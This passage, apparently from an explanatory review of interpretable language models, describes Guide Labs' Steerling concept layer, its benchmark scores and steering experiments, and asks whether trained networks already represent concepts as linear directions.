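A developer can therefore calculate how much each named concept contributed to a word. In the finished base model, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions, and ε accounted for the rest. Removing ε would have raised the concepts' share to 100%, but in a smaller test this reduced capability too much.

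Guide Labs compared Steerling with six older open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Steerling averaged 51.6%, ahead of LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind the other four, which ranged from 60.0% to 67.3%. Guide Labs points out that all six used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training as Steerling. The models also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate how much the concept layer reduces performance. Guide Labs also trained much smaller models with and without the layer, and found that the reduction did not grow with scale.

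To test steering, Guide Labs took 72 random concepts and added each concept's direction to the activity of several layers. It scored the results as Wu and colleagues did, but with only two ratings, each from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
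| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of Steerling's concepts did not respond to steering at any strength, even though the model used their directions in its own calculations. Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of steering during training. The further training included short phases in which the model learned to respond to added concepts, and the steering score rose almost to the level prompting had reached earlier. Steerling, like the image classifiers trained with simulated edits, became easier to control when its training included the kind of change that developers would later make.

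The makers ran all these tests themselves. The exact formula gives only the effect of changing a concept's contribution just before the output layer, but steering acts on earlier layers, and each new word then influences the words that follow. Some side effects are still easy to calculate. Simply subtracting a concept for academic publishing from the output would have made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept lowered their scores. The makers therefore subtract it only from words that the concept favours.

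*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) claims that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is only a result of how people design models. It reports that language models built according to its theory match equivalent opaque ones. One of the theory's requirements is that a model's concepts fully determine its output. Steerling's named concepts alone don't meet this requirement, because the unnamed ones and ε also affect the output.

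### Are trained networks already nearly linear?

Some researchers suspect that developers may not need special designs to make a network controllable, because ordinary networks already represent most concepts as directions in their internal activity. If so, a developer could find a concept's direction and add or remove it, much as one changes a term in a weighted sum. Several observations support this view. Linear classifiers can detect many concepts in a network's activity, and erasing a direction can reduce a bias. Averaging the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point also often produces a working network.

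The idea that networks are linear in their weights and the idea that they represent features as directions need separate evidence. The usual objection, that linear approximations can't explain how networks learn features, is a strong one against the first idea. It doesn't rule out the second, because a network can learn its features in a very nonlinear way and still end up representing them as directions.

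The evidence on weights is mixed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites studies in which language models stayed nearly linear during fine-tuning, but the RoBERTa experiments found a gap that a moderate penalty only partly closed. In theory, many networks approach their linear approximation as their layers get wider. But *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) found that a simplified form of attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different words, moved further from its linear approximation as width increased.

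There is much better evidence that a network's internal activity contains readable directions than that developers can control the network through them. In the steering experiments, probes detected concepts almost perfectly but worked poorly for making the network produce them. Researchers also search mostly with linear tools, which would miss anything a network represents in another way.

A developer can check whether a network responds linearly to an edit. If it does, doubling the strength of the edit doubles the change in the output scores, and two edits made together change the scores by the sum of their separate effects. A network may respond linearly to small edits but not to large ones, because a larger edit can switch hidden units on or off.
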